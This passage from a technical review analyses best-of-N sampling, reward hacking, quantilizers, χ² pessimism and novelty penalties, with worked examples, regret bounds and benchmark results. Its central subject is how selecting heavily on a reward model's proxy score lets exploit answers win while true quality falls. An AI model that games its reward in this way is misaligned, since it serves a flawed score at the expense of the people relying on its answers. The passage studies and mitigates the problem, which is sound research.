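Either kind of error can be large while the other is small. A reward model that doubles every true reward has no pairwise error but can have a huge squared error. Sriraman and Block give an example of the reverse, in which one answer in ten is excellent and the rest differ only slightly from one another in quality. Random scoring errors slightly larger than those differences barely affect the squared error, but they make the reward model get at least 20% of comparisons wrong. A small pairwise error is therefore a demanding assumption when many answers are nearly equal in quality.

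### The part of a policy that lies above a cap

The theory still needs a way to describe how far the comparison policy $\pi^\star$ is from the base model. Sriraman and Block argue that the χ² divergence was a natural choice only because it pairs with squared error in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. They use the *$\mathcal E_M$ divergence*, which is the amount of the policy's probability left over after capping every density ratio at $M$:

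$$\mathcal E_M(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-M\right\}\right]$$

A policy that always returns the good answer has a density ratio of 11.1. With a cap of 5, only 0.45 of its probability fits under the cap, so the divergence $\mathcal E_5$ is 0.55. The divergence falls to 0.1 with a cap of 10, and to zero with a cap of 11.1 or more.

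The divergence $\mathcal E_M$ is also the smallest total variation distance between $\pi^\star$ and any policy that respects the cap. Block and Yury Polyanskiy had earlier shown that it governs how many draws are needed to imitate a distribution. $\mathcal E_M$ is at most $C/M$, where $C$ is the average coverage coefficient from the previous section, so little probability lies above a high cap when average coverage is good.

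### Upper and lower bounds

Regret now means the shortfall in true win rate against a fresh base-model answer. Up to a constant factor, Sriraman and Block bound the regret of best-of-N by

$$N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}+\mathcal E_M(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}$$

The $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ term accounts for reward hacking and grows with $N$, while the divergence term accounts for good answers too rare to appear among the candidates and shrinks with $N$.

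The proof moves from the comparison policy to best-of-N in three steps:

1. Replace the comparison policy with the nearest policy whose density ratios are at most $M$. This costs at most $\mathcal E_M$ in win rate. Then let the reward model judge the comparisons. A policy capped at $M$ makes disagreements between the two judges at most $M$ times as common as they are among base-model answers, so this costs at most $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$.
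2. As in Huang and colleagues' proof, compare best-of-N with a rejection sampler that imitates the capped policy using the same $N$ draws. With the reward model as judge, best-of-N does at least as well as this sampler, which falls short of the capped policy by at most $\tfrac12e^{-N/M}$ because it sometimes accepts nothing.
3. Let the true reward judge again. Best-of-N has density ratios of at most $N$, so this costs at most $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$.

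The terms add up to $\mathcal E_M+(M+N)\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\tfrac12e^{-N/M}$ for any $M$, and substituting the $M$ chosen above gives the theorem. In the three-answer example, with a comparison policy that always returns the good answer, the sum is smallest near $N=9$, where it is 0.62. The actual regret there is 0.27, so the bound is loose but not vacuous.

Since $\mathcal E_M\le C/M$, we can choose $N$ by balancing $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ against $C/N$, ignoring logarithms. This gives an optimal $N$ of $\sqrt{C/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$ and a regret of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}}$. For $C=10$ and a pairwise error of one in ten thousand, the optimal $N$ is about 316 and the regret is around 0.03. The regret formula resembles the $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ that Huang and colleagues obtained with pessimism, which best-of-N could not generally reach. The two results are compatible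 because they assume different things about the reward model and measure different losses.

For the lower bound, Sriraman and Block assume that every single answer has a negligible base probability, as most long texts do. For any method that selects among sampled answers, and any $\varepsilon$ below ½, they construct a problem with pairwise error at most $\varepsilon$ on which the regret is at least a constant times

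$$\min_{M\ge1}\big\{M\varepsilon+\mathcal E_M(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}$$

As in Huang and colleagues' lower bound, the reward model gives every answer the same score. Whatever the selection method, at least half of the base model's probability falls on answers that the method makes at most twice as likely. An adversary can choose a set $A$ of these answers, with total base probability $\varepsilon$, to be the only good ones. The method then returns an answer from $A$ with probability at most $2\varepsilon$, while a comparison policy can do so with probability $M\varepsilon$. The regret is at least half the difference, or $(M-2)\varepsilon/2$. Best-of-N matches this limit up to logarithmic factors, so no other selection rule can have a much better worst-case guarantee on win rate.

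Best-of-N can need many samples even with a perfect reward model. If only the top 1% of answers are good, a batch without one has a win-rate regret of 0.5, and keeping the average regret below 0.01 takes a batch of about 390 samples.

The results extend to win rates against another opponent, such as a strong model used as a benchmark. If the opponent is at most $L$ times as likely as the base model to produce any given answer, the reward-hacking term grows by a factor of $L$. But a different model may write answers that the base model almost never would, which makes $L$ enormous and the guarantee too weak to be useful.

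### Why severe errors barely move a win rate

A win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse an answer is, so a terrible answer to one prompt in a thousand lowers it by at most 0.001, whether that answer is a dull paragraph or instructions that get somebody killed. Expected reward has no such limit, because one sufficiently bad outcome can outweigh all the others.

Sriraman and Block attribute the difference between the two theories to this property. Lower-bound constructions for expected reward usually assign high reward to a small set of answers that the base model rarely gives. This hardly changes a win rate, so the constructions that show best-of-N is suboptimal for expected reward don't work for win rate.

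They also prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of expected reward. In their construction, the reward model gives the same top score to, for example, a tenth of the base model's answers. A few of these are worthless, but the method cannot distinguish them from the rest. The worthless answers can be so rare that they hardly change the win rate, yet the loss of expected reward can still be arbitrarily large if the other top-scoring answers are valuable enough.

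In the three-answer example, suppose the exploit causes real harm and has a true reward of −100 instead of zero. The result of every comparison stays the same because the exploit already ranked last.

| Rule | True win rate | True reward if exploit = 0 | True reward if exploit = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.522 | −0.48 |
| Best-of-18 | 0.723 | 0.623 | −15.9 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.504 | 0.420 | −47.0 |

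Best-of-N reaches its highest true win rate here at $N = 18$. A developer who looked only at win rate would choose that $N$ in both cases, although in the harmful case the best choice in the table is not to select at all. Win rate is a sensible measure for choosing between two styles of summary, where no answer can do serious harm, but a poor one for a medical or security application in which a few answers account for most of the possible damage.

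Win rate depends on how often bad answers appear, and best-of-64 selects so many answers that exploit the reward that its true win rate falls back to almost 50%. So even when judged by win rate, best-of-N can still lead to reward hacking if $N$ is too large.

### A random draw from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block propose a variant in which extra samples do not increase the pressure on the reward model. The developer chooses a cap $M$ and a number of samples $N$:

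1. Draw $N$ answers from the base model and score them.
2. Keep the $k=\lceil N/M\rceil$ answers with the highest scores, breaking ties at random.
3. Return one of those $k$ answers, each with equal probability.

With $M=10$ and $N=100$, the sampler returns a random answer from the ten best. If $N$ is no larger than $M$, then $k=1$ and the rule is ordinary best-of-N.

The rule comes from maximising expected proxy reward minus $R_{\max}\,\mathcal E_M(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where scores lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Once an answer's density ratio reaches the cap $M$, each further unit of probability moved onto it raises expected reward by at most $R_{\max}$ and raises the penalty by $R_{\max}$, so exceeding the cap never improves the objective. The best policy gives the highest-scoring answers a density ratio of $M$ until it runs out of probability, which happens when it has covered the top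 $1/M$ of the base model's answers. In the limit of many samples, the sampler therefore draws from the base model restricted to its top $1/M$, which is the same distribution that rewind-and-repeat produces with its threshold at that point.

The cap holds at every $N$, including small ones. Each candidate is an ordinary base-model draw, and the sampler returns it with probability at most $1/k$. No answer can therefore become more than $N/k$ times as likely as before, and $N/k$ is at most $M$. The three-step proof then works as it did for best-of-N, with $M$ in place of $N$ in the last step, and bounds the regret, up to a constant factor, by

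$$\mathcal E_M(\pi^\star\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\frac1N$$

Only $1/N$ depends on the number of samples, so the guarantee improves as $N$ grows. The actual win rate need not improve at every step. With continuous scores and the reward model as judge, it is exactly

$$1-\frac{k+1}{2(N+1)}$$

For $M=10$, the win rate is 0.909 with ten samples but falls to 0.875 with eleven, because the sampler then chooses between the top two answers instead of returning the best one. The win rate is 0.929 at 20 samples and 0.946 at 100, and it approaches 0.95 as $N$ grows. A developer should therefore make $N$ a multiple of $M$.

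Sriraman and Block also state that the sampler's distribution is within a total variation distance of $1/N$ of the ideal top fraction. This cannot be right for small batches. With $M=N=10$, all ten candidates fall outside the true top tenth 35% of the time, so the distance is at least 0.35. The regret bound still holds because its $1/N$ comes from the exact win-rate formula.

### The top tenth compared with best-of-N and χ² pessimism

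For continuous scores and with the reward model as judge, the ideal top tenth compares with best-of-N as follows.

| Rule | KL from base model | Win rate | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 0.909 | 10 |
| Best-of-19 | 2.00 | 0.950 | 19 |
| Best-of-26 | 2.30 | 0.963 | 26 |
| Top tenth | 2.30 | 0.950 | 10 |

The top tenth has a KL divergence of $\log 10\approx2.30$, about the same as best-of-26, and a slightly lower win rate, so it falls just below best-of-26 on a plot of win rate against KL. However, best-of-26 can make an answer up to 26 times as likely as under the base model, and the largest increases go to the highest-scoring answers, where there is the least evidence for the reward model's scores. The top tenth makes no answer more than 10 times as likely, and it has the highest win rate of any policy within that limit.

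In the three-answer example, good answers and exploits together make up exactly a tenth of the base model's output, so the top tenth contains no ordinary answers. Sampling from it gives the good answer 90% of the time and the exploit 10% of the time.

| Rule | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | True reward | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-18 | 0.150 | 0.684 | 0.165 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
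| χ² policy, β = 0.032 | 0 | 0.844 | 0.156 | 0.675 | 0.807 |
| Top tenth | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.720 | 0.860 |

The true reward of 0.72 is the limit as the number of samples grows. With $M=10$, the sampler reaches 0.62 with ten draws, 0.68 with 100 and 0.71 with 1,000. The cap also fits this example perfectly, which makes the rule look better than it would with another cap. The top fifth would have a true reward of 0.61 and the top twentieth 0.64, while the top hundredth would consist entirely of exploits. Sriraman and Block accept that $M$ needs tuning just as $N$ does, and expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a developer doesn't need a guarantee that holds as $N$ grows.

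The χ² policy does worse here because it gives more weight to higher scores even among the answers it keeps, so it makes exploits 15.6 times as likely and good answers 9.4 times as likely. Sriraman and Block use an example with the same structure to prove that, even at the best β, the χ² policy's win-rate regret can exceed the top fraction's by any factor. In the three-answer example, the factor is about 1.6. If the reward model scored good answers at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the χ² policy at its best setting would return exploits 36% of the time, while the top tenth would still return them 10% of the time.

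This advantage depends on the high scores being wrong. If the exploit were an excellent answer worth 1.0, the top tenth would have a true reward of 0.82, slightly below the χ² policy's 0.831. Weighting all answers in the top fraction equally protects against false differences in score, but it also ignores real differences in quality.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed the same rule for AI agents in general about a decade earlier and called it *quantilization*. Sriraman and Block do not cite that work. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer as an agent that picks a random action from the top $n$% of some distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. The distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. Taylor worried about goals that leave something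 out, such as an instruction to make money on the stock market that does not mention avoiding a crash. An agent that searches for the best action might find one that causes a crash, but a human trader would rarely take such an action.

Taylor proved a guarantee about harm that needs no assumption about the reward model. Let $c(y)\ge0$ be the cost of answer $y$, which nobody needs to know or be able to measure. If $w(y)$ is the density ratio of a policy $\pi$ and never exceeds $M$, then

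$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(y)]=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)\,c(y)\ \le\ M\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,c(y)=M\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c(y)]$$

A random draw from the top tenth therefore has at most ten times the base model's expected harm, and a draw from the top hundredth has at most a hundred times. Unlike a win rate, this bound accounts for the severity of the harm.

The converse also holds. If a policy makes some answer more than $M$ times as likely, then a cost that is zero for every other answer rises more than $M$-fold in expectation. A policy can therefore guarantee an $M$-fold limit for every possible cost only if it respects the cap, and the best such policy takes the top $1/M$. In this sense, MIRI reports, quantilization is optimal among strategies with this guarantee. Best-of-N also provides the guarantee, with $M=N$, but the limit rises with every extra sample.

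The LessWrong reference page *Quantilization* describes a quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. It is hard to obtain a trustworthy distribution of human behaviour for an agent that chooses among real-world actions. A quantilizer for text is easy to run, however, because the language model supplies the distribution and the reward model ranks the samples.

The guarantee is relative to the base model, so it is only as good as that model. With the harmful exploit worth −100, the expected harm per answer is 1 point for the base model and 10 points for the top tenth, which is the most the guarantee allows. Better ordinary answers add less than a third of a point. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend strongly on the chosen distribution and perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

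They also perform poorly in repeated games, because the caps multiply. If an assistant draws from the top tenth at each of three successive steps, it can make a particular sequence of answers 1,000 times as likely as under the base model. After six steps, the factor can reach a million. If the combination of answers causes the harm, the expected harm can rise by the same factor. Selecting once among complete sequences would keep the limit at ten, but the developer would have to generate every candidate in full before choosing one.

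## Why true quality rises and then falls as samples are added

The case for replacing best-of-N depends on how often extra samples make answers worse and whether a developer can avoid this by choosing N well. The three-answer example shows how extra samples can lower quality.

### The three-answer example

Best-of-N returns an ordinary answer only if all N candidates are ordinary, which has probability $0.9^N$. It avoids the exploit only if no candidate is an exploit, which has probability $0.99^N$. The expected true reward is therefore

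$$0.5\cdot0.9^N+0.8\,(0.99^N-0.9^N)=0.8\cdot0.99^N-0.3\cdot0.9^N$$

| N | Share of exploits | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.532 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.611 | 0.572 |
| 16 | 0.149 | 0.774 | 0.626 |
| 64 | 0.474 | 0.895 | 0.420 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, while the true reward peaks at N = 14. From N = 42 onwards, selection is worse than returning a single random answer.

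The effect of one more draw on true quality depends on the highest-scoring candidate so far. If that candidate is ordinary, a good draw raises quality by 0.3 and an exploit lowers it by 0.5, for an average gain of 0.022 per draw. If it is already good, only an exploit can displace it, and the average loss is 0.008. After the first draw, the top candidate is much more likely to be ordinary than good, so the second draw adds 0.019 on average. After 14 draws, it is ordinary 23% of the time and good 64% of the time, and the two effects almost cancel. Further draws lower average quality because the top candidate is now too rarely ordinary for the gains to offset the losses from exploits displacing good answers.

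Rarer exploits delay the decline. If exploits made up one answer in 1,000 and the share of good answers rose to compensate, the true reward would peak at 0.765 with N = 35. It would still be 0.750 at N = 64, so an experiment that stopped there would barely show the problem. Selection would beat a single draw until N passed 400.

### How many times the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues give a general theorem about the shape of this curve. They consider selection rules with a single strength setting, such as N, and assume that proxy scores are continuous, so no two answers tie. The theorem has three conditions:

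1. When the setting increases, the density ratio between the stronger and the weaker rule rises with the score. For best-of-4 against best-of-2, the ratio at rank $u$ is $4u^3/2u=2u^2$, which does rise.
2. The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the setting also rises with the score. For best-of-N this rate is $1/N+\log u$.
3. The true reward is bounded and never negative.

Under certain conditions, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as samples are added or has exactly one turning point. Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson meet these conditions, but the result is not guaranteed for soft best-of-N.

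The theorem is false as stated. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 1 if its proxy rank is below 0.5 or between 0.9 and 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then $0.5^N-0.9^N+0.999^N$. This is 0.599 at N = 1, 0.393 at N = 3, 0.946 at N = 50 and 0.368 at N = 1,000, so the curve falls, rises and then falls again. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N.

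A corrected version for best-of-N needs one more condition. Order the answers by proxy score, and suppose that the true reward changes in steps, by $d_i$ at rank $u_i$. Let $r_{\text{top}}$ be the true reward of the highest-scoring answers. The returned answer has a rank below $u_i$ with probability $u_i^N$, so the expected true reward is

$$r_{\text{top}}-\sum_i d_i\,u_i^N$$

The slope of this curve is a sum of exponentials whose coefficients have the same signs as the $d_i$. By a version of Descartes' rule of signs, such a sum crosses zero at most as many times as its coefficients change sign. The curve therefore changes direction at most as many times as the true reward does as the proxy score rises. In the three-answer example, the true reward rises by 0.3 and then falls by 0.8, so the curve changes direction at most once.

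If true quality changes direction at most once as samples are added, it can follow four patterns. Changing only the true rewards of the three kinds of answer can produce all four, as this table shows with the base probabilities and proxy scores held fixed.

| Case, as Khalaf and colleagues name it | True rewards, from lowest to highest proxy score | N = 1 | N = 17 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
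| Monotonic improvement | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Reward hacking | 0.5, 0.8, 0 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Reward grokking | 0.5, 0, 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Immediate decline | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The theorem that Khalaf and colleagues call "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" limits how many times true quality can switch between rising and falling as N grows. Despite the name, neither the original nor the corrected version implies that quality must eventually decline. Steady improvement is one of the four cases, and whether quality declines at all depends on the reward model. In the "grokking" case, a developer who tried only small values of N would wrongly conclude that selection does harm.

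They also offer a test for telling the cases apart, based on whether the true reward is rising or falling at the lowest and highest proxy ranks. The test fails on the three-answer example, which is a case of reward hacking. The true reward there is flat at both ends, so the example meets their conditions for both steady improvement and immediate decline.

Two other comparisons are more reliable. Going from one sample to two changes the expected true reward by twice the covariance between true reward and proxy rank among base-model answers, so the second sample helps whenever better answers tend to score higher. With very many samples, whether adding more raises or lowers the expected true reward depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are better or worse than those just below them. They can be worse even when better answers strongly tend to score higher overall.

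### Early measurements with a synthetic true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements at every value of N would have been expensive, so they treated one large reward model as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and compared the proxy and true rewards as selection became stronger. Khalaf and colleagues later used the same design.

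For best-of-N, Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted the gain in true reward with the curve

$$d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. With $b=0$ the gain grows as the square root of the divergence, like Mroueh's ceiling on reward. The second term represents the damage from the proxy's errors. The curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ with a gain of $a^2/4b$, and the whole gain disappears at $d=a/b$, which is four times the divergence at the peak.

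This curve summarizes their measurements, and other reward models need not follow it. In the three-answer example, the gain peaks at a divergence of 1.28 nats and has disappeared by 2.4, whereas a curve of this form with the same peak would reach zero at 5.1. Any such curve with a positive $b$ must eventually fall, so extrapolating it beyond the data can predict a decline that never happens. The synthetic true reward is also a language model, so the experiment doesn't capture any mistakes it shares with the proxy.

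### Tests on mathematics and safety prompts

Huang and colleagues ran a broader test with answers that they could check. They used five open base models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion. The questions came from three benchmarks:

- GSM8K, a set of school word problems
- MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems
- the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam

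For each question they generated about 20,000 answers, then simulated selection by repeatedly drawing batches of up to 8,192 from that pool.

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-N at first raised accuracy on GSM8K and then lowered it, while the proxy reward kept rising. The results at N = 8,192 depended heavily on the reward model. The next table shows them for Mistral-7B as percentage changes from the accuracy of a single answer. The χ² columns are for Inference-Time Pessimism with its best β.

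| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, χ² | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −12 | +4 | −20 | +10 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +22 | +25 | +47 | +46 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +58 | +57 | +133 | +130 |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +64 | +53 | +102 | +91 |

Across the four base models in the tables, best-of-8,192 was less accurate than a single answer in nine of the eleven combinations that used the OASST reward model, and in none of the 33 that used another reward model. Five of the nine drops in accuracy were more than twice the reported margin of error, and four of those five were on GSM8K, the largest of the question sets.

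These counts only partly measure how often more sampling hurts, because best-of-8,192 can beat a single answer and still be worse than best-of-100. The tables give accuracy only at the largest N, and the peaks appear only in plots. Huang and colleagues report that in some of the other combinations, accuracy never fell as N grew.

They also looked at why a good reward model might avoid the decline. For one GSM8K question, they plotted the scores of right and wrong answers from Gemma-2-2B. Under ArmoRM, the highest-scoring answer was right. In such a case, the probability that best-of-N selects a right answer approaches 1 as N grows, even if many wrong answers score above many right ones. Accuracy on a set of right-or-wrong questions therefore approaches the share of questions whose top-scoring answer is right.

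A weak reward model also caused the decline that Aminian and colleagues found on prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. That model, Beaver, has 7 billion parameters, while ArmoRM, the stronger one in their comparison, has 8 billion, so size alone does not determine whether a reward model is safe to optimise. The result is somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o, which judged how safe the answers were, was given definitions for scores of 0, 1 and 2 but then told to give a score of 1, 2 or 3.

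*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that accuracy rose and then fell on GSM8K, using three base models and 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 test questions. The proxy score kept rising after accuracy had peaked. But the scores came from another version of the OpenAssistant reward model, in the same family as OASST, so the experiment adds little evidence about stronger reward models.

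The reward models in these tests are far smaller than the systems leading developers use in 2026, and none of the experiments measured how true quality changes with N for a reward model of that size. The blind spot in NVIDIA's olympiad verifier shows that more capable graders still make systematic errors, but that system chose among at most three proofs per problem, too few to show whether a larger N would have lowered true quality. A better reward model should at least make the decline start at a larger N, as rarer exploits did in the three-answer example.

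### Whether tuning N is enough

Huang and colleagues describe tuned best-of-N and their χ² sampler as performing similarly, whereas Sriraman and Block read the same experiments as mostly favouring best-of-N. The published tables do not show which description is better, because they compare the χ² sampler at its best β with best-of-N at a fixed 8,192 samples, which favours the χ² sampler. Even so, best-of-N had the higher average accuracy in 14 of the 22 combinations that used the two larger reward models, though in only one of the 22 that used the two smaller ones, with one tie. Most of the differences are within the margin of error, but the pattern suggests that the χ² sampler's pessimism helps mainly when the reward model is weak and can prevent correct selections when it is strong.

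The choice of tasks also limits how well these results test the theory, which predicts little difference between the two methods on right-or-wrong questions. Huang and colleagues tried one open-ended task, using 128 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to distinguish the methods. They did not test proofs or long essays, where the theory predicts a larger advantage for pessimism.

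Tuning N requires some way of observing true quality, since the proxy reward keeps rising after true quality peaks. Huang and colleagues add that a developer may be unable to tell where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt. Adding a second prompt to the three-answer example shows how much this matters. One answer in 100 is an exploit on the first prompt, but only one in 1,000 is on the second, where good answers make up the difference.

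| Rule | Average true reward, one setting for both prompts | Average true reward, separate settings |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.683 (N = 20) | 0.696 (N = 14 and 35) |
| χ² policy | 0.729 (β = 0.03) | 0.731 (β = 0.032 and 0.030) |

Using the same N across prompts loses little quality here, and using the same β loses almost none. Huang and colleagues likewise found that their sampler resists reward hacking over a range of β, although they still had to tune β to avoid it completely. But the same β does not always work across prompts. If good answers and exploits were both ten times rarer than on the first prompt, the best N would rise from 14 to 147, and the best β would fall from 0.032 to 0.0032. A developer using either rule would need to know how hard the prompt was.

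Tuning N keeps the developer from sampling past the peak, but it does not make the reward model better at distinguishing exploits from good answers. At the best N in the original example, 13% of the returned answers are still exploits.

Schweisthal and colleagues offer a way to choose N from records that a company might already have. Each record contains a prompt, one answer from the base model and one measurement of true quality, such as whether the user's task succeeded. The method relies on best-of-N's density ratio, which depends only on an answer's rank:

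1. Draw fresh answers to each recorded prompt and score them with the reward model.
2. Estimate the recorded answer's rank $u$ from the share of fresh answers that score below it.
3. Weight the recorded outcome by the density ratio at that rank, $Nu^{N-1}$.
4. Repeat the weighting for each candidate value of N, using the same fresh answers.

Large values of N are hard to evaluate this way because almost all the weight falls on the few recorded answers with very high ranks. At N = 64, 1,000 records provide roughly as much information as 31 outcomes observed under best-of-64. To reduce the resulting noise, Schweisthal and colleagues first fit a model that predicts true quality, then use the weighted records only to correct its errors. With enough data, their estimate remains valid even if the fitted model is wrong. HedgeTune, by contrast, requires a true reward for every sampled candidate.

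Picking the N with the highest estimate can still go wrong, because that estimate may be highest by chance. A more cautious rule computes, for each candidate N, a lower confidence bound on the improvement over the base model, and picks the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, the rule sets N to 1 and the user gets an ordinary answer. The bounds hold for all candidates at once, so choosing among them does not invalidate the guarantee. With enough records, the chosen N is unlikely to make answers worse on average than the base model's. It can still make them worse on particular prompts, because the rule applies the same N to every prompt.

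## Setting the amount of caution for each answer, prompt or task

Choosing one N or β for a whole task treats the reward model as equally reliable on every prompt and answer. Several researchers argue that no fixed setting can be right, because a reward model may judge most answers well and a few very badly, and may do better on some prompts than on others. To decide how far to trust the scores, they use the text of each answer, the distribution of scores for a prompt, or a small set of answers whose true quality is known.

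### A penalty for unusual answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block adjust the score of each answer separately. Their method, *caution*, lowers the score of any answer that looks unlike the base model's usual output:

1. Freeze the reward model. Its inner layers turn an answer into a long list of numbers, called features, from which the last layer computes the score.
2. Train a second, simpler network to predict these features from the text, using only ordinary answers from the base model.
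3. For each new candidate $y$, compute the squared distance $a(y)$ between the predicted and actual features.
4. Return the candidate with the highest value of $\hat r(y)-\lambda\,a(y)$.

The second network learns to predict the features of typical answers and has no training that would make it accurate on others, so a large error suggests that an answer is unusual. A linear version shows why. Suppose the features are $W^\star y$, the prediction is $Wy$, and training starts from $W=W_0$. If every training answer lies in some subspace $V$, each training step changes $W$ only in the directions of $V$. Training therefore makes $W$ match $W^\star$ inside $V$ and leaves it at $W_0$ outside. The remaining error is

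$$a(y)=\big\|(W_0-W^\star)\,y_\perp\big\|^2$$

where $y_\perp$ is the part of $y$ outside $V$. The error is zero for answers like the training ones and grows with the square of the distance from them.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used the same error as a bonus, called curiosity, to make programs explore unfamiliar situations. Caution uses the error as a penalty instead. It needs prompts but no human labels, and the penalty takes about as much compute as the score.

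The penalty adds information that the scores do not contain. Suppose the prediction errors in the three-answer example are 0.1 for ordinary answers, 0.2 for good ones and 0.8 for exploits. With λ = 1 the adjusted scores are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, so good answers rank first and exploits last. Best-of-64 with these scores has a true reward of 0.80, compared with 0.42 without the penalty. Good answers rank first for any λ between 1/3 and 3. With a smaller λ exploits rank first, and with a larger one ordinary answers do.

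But the penalty measures how unusual an answer is, not how wrong it is. If the exploit were an excellent answer worth 1.0, the same penalty would reject it, and best-of-64 would stay at 0.80 instead of reaching 0.895. The theorem in which caution beats best-of-N excludes this case by assuming that true quality depends only on directions inside $V$, so penalising everything outside $V$ loses nothing of value. The method also has trouble with exploits that the base model produces often, because they appear in the second network's training data and so don't look unusual.

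Yu, Wu and Block tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and an OpenAssistant reward model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems, then applied it to GSM8K and two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (a wide range of reasoning tasks). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

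| Candidates ranked by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution raises accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points, from 71.5% to 81.1%. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative, and it compares caution at its best N with the reward model at N = 512. The paper also states that accuracy rises with every increase in N, but its results show a fall of 1.5 points from the peak.

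On the other two benchmarks, selecting by the penalty alone works better than combining it with the reward model's score. Yu, Wu and Block attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, on which the reward model gives higher scores to answers that merely look careful.

Formatting may explain part of the result. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final number after a special marker, and Yu, Wu and Block report that the reward model often gives higher scores to long answers that omit it. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. They add that many answers to easy problems contain the right number in the wrong format, and that the penalty filters these out. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions offer only a few possible answers, so an accuracy of 1.7% is well below what guessing should achieve. This suggests that many of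 the selected answers were in a form the grader could not parse. A penalty that detects bad formatting is useful, but it may miss a subtle error in a well-formatted answer.

In two further tests, the penalty's usefulness depended on the second network's architecture and the features it predicted. When the second network had the same architecture as the reward model, it predicted the features more accurately but selected worse answers, with an accuracy of 78–80% at N = 512, against 81–82% for the simpler networks. A very good predictor also does well on unusual answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them. Accuracy was much lower when the features came from a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, and no mixture of that penalty with the score beat the peak accuracy of the reward model alone. The theorem assumes a random target network, so it does not explain why the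 reward model's features matter so much in practice.

The experiments vary λ from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone), so λ there is the penalty's share of a weighted average. The best value on GSM8K was 0.8, which gives the penalty four times the weight of the reward model's score. At that setting, being cautious mostly means preferring typical answers, and the reward model has less influence on the choice.

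### The shape of the scores near the top

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set the amount of caution separately for each prompt. They look at how closely the scores crowd together near the maximum. With scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, they model the share of base-model answers within $u$ of the maximum as

$$P(1-\hat r\le u)\approx u^{1/\kappa}$$

About 32% of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum when κ is 4, compared with 1% when κ is 1 and one in 100 million when κ is ¼.

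They call a large κ a "heavy tail", which here means that many answers score close to the maximum. This is nearly the opposite of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, where scores have no upper limit and a few answers score extremely high. The name comes from the quantity $1/(1-\hat r)$, which has a heavy tail in the usual sense when many scores are close to 1.

Hsu and colleagues argue that a large κ brings a high risk of reward hacking, so the sampler should mainly limit its divergence from the base model. As β shrinks, the term for the reward model's errors in their regret bound grows as $1/\beta^2$ under exponential weights but stays bounded under linear ones. At small κ, they argue, this term is mild under either rule, and the difficulty is picking out the rare high-scoring answers, which linear weights favour too weakly. They therefore want steep weights at small κ and gentler ones at large κ.

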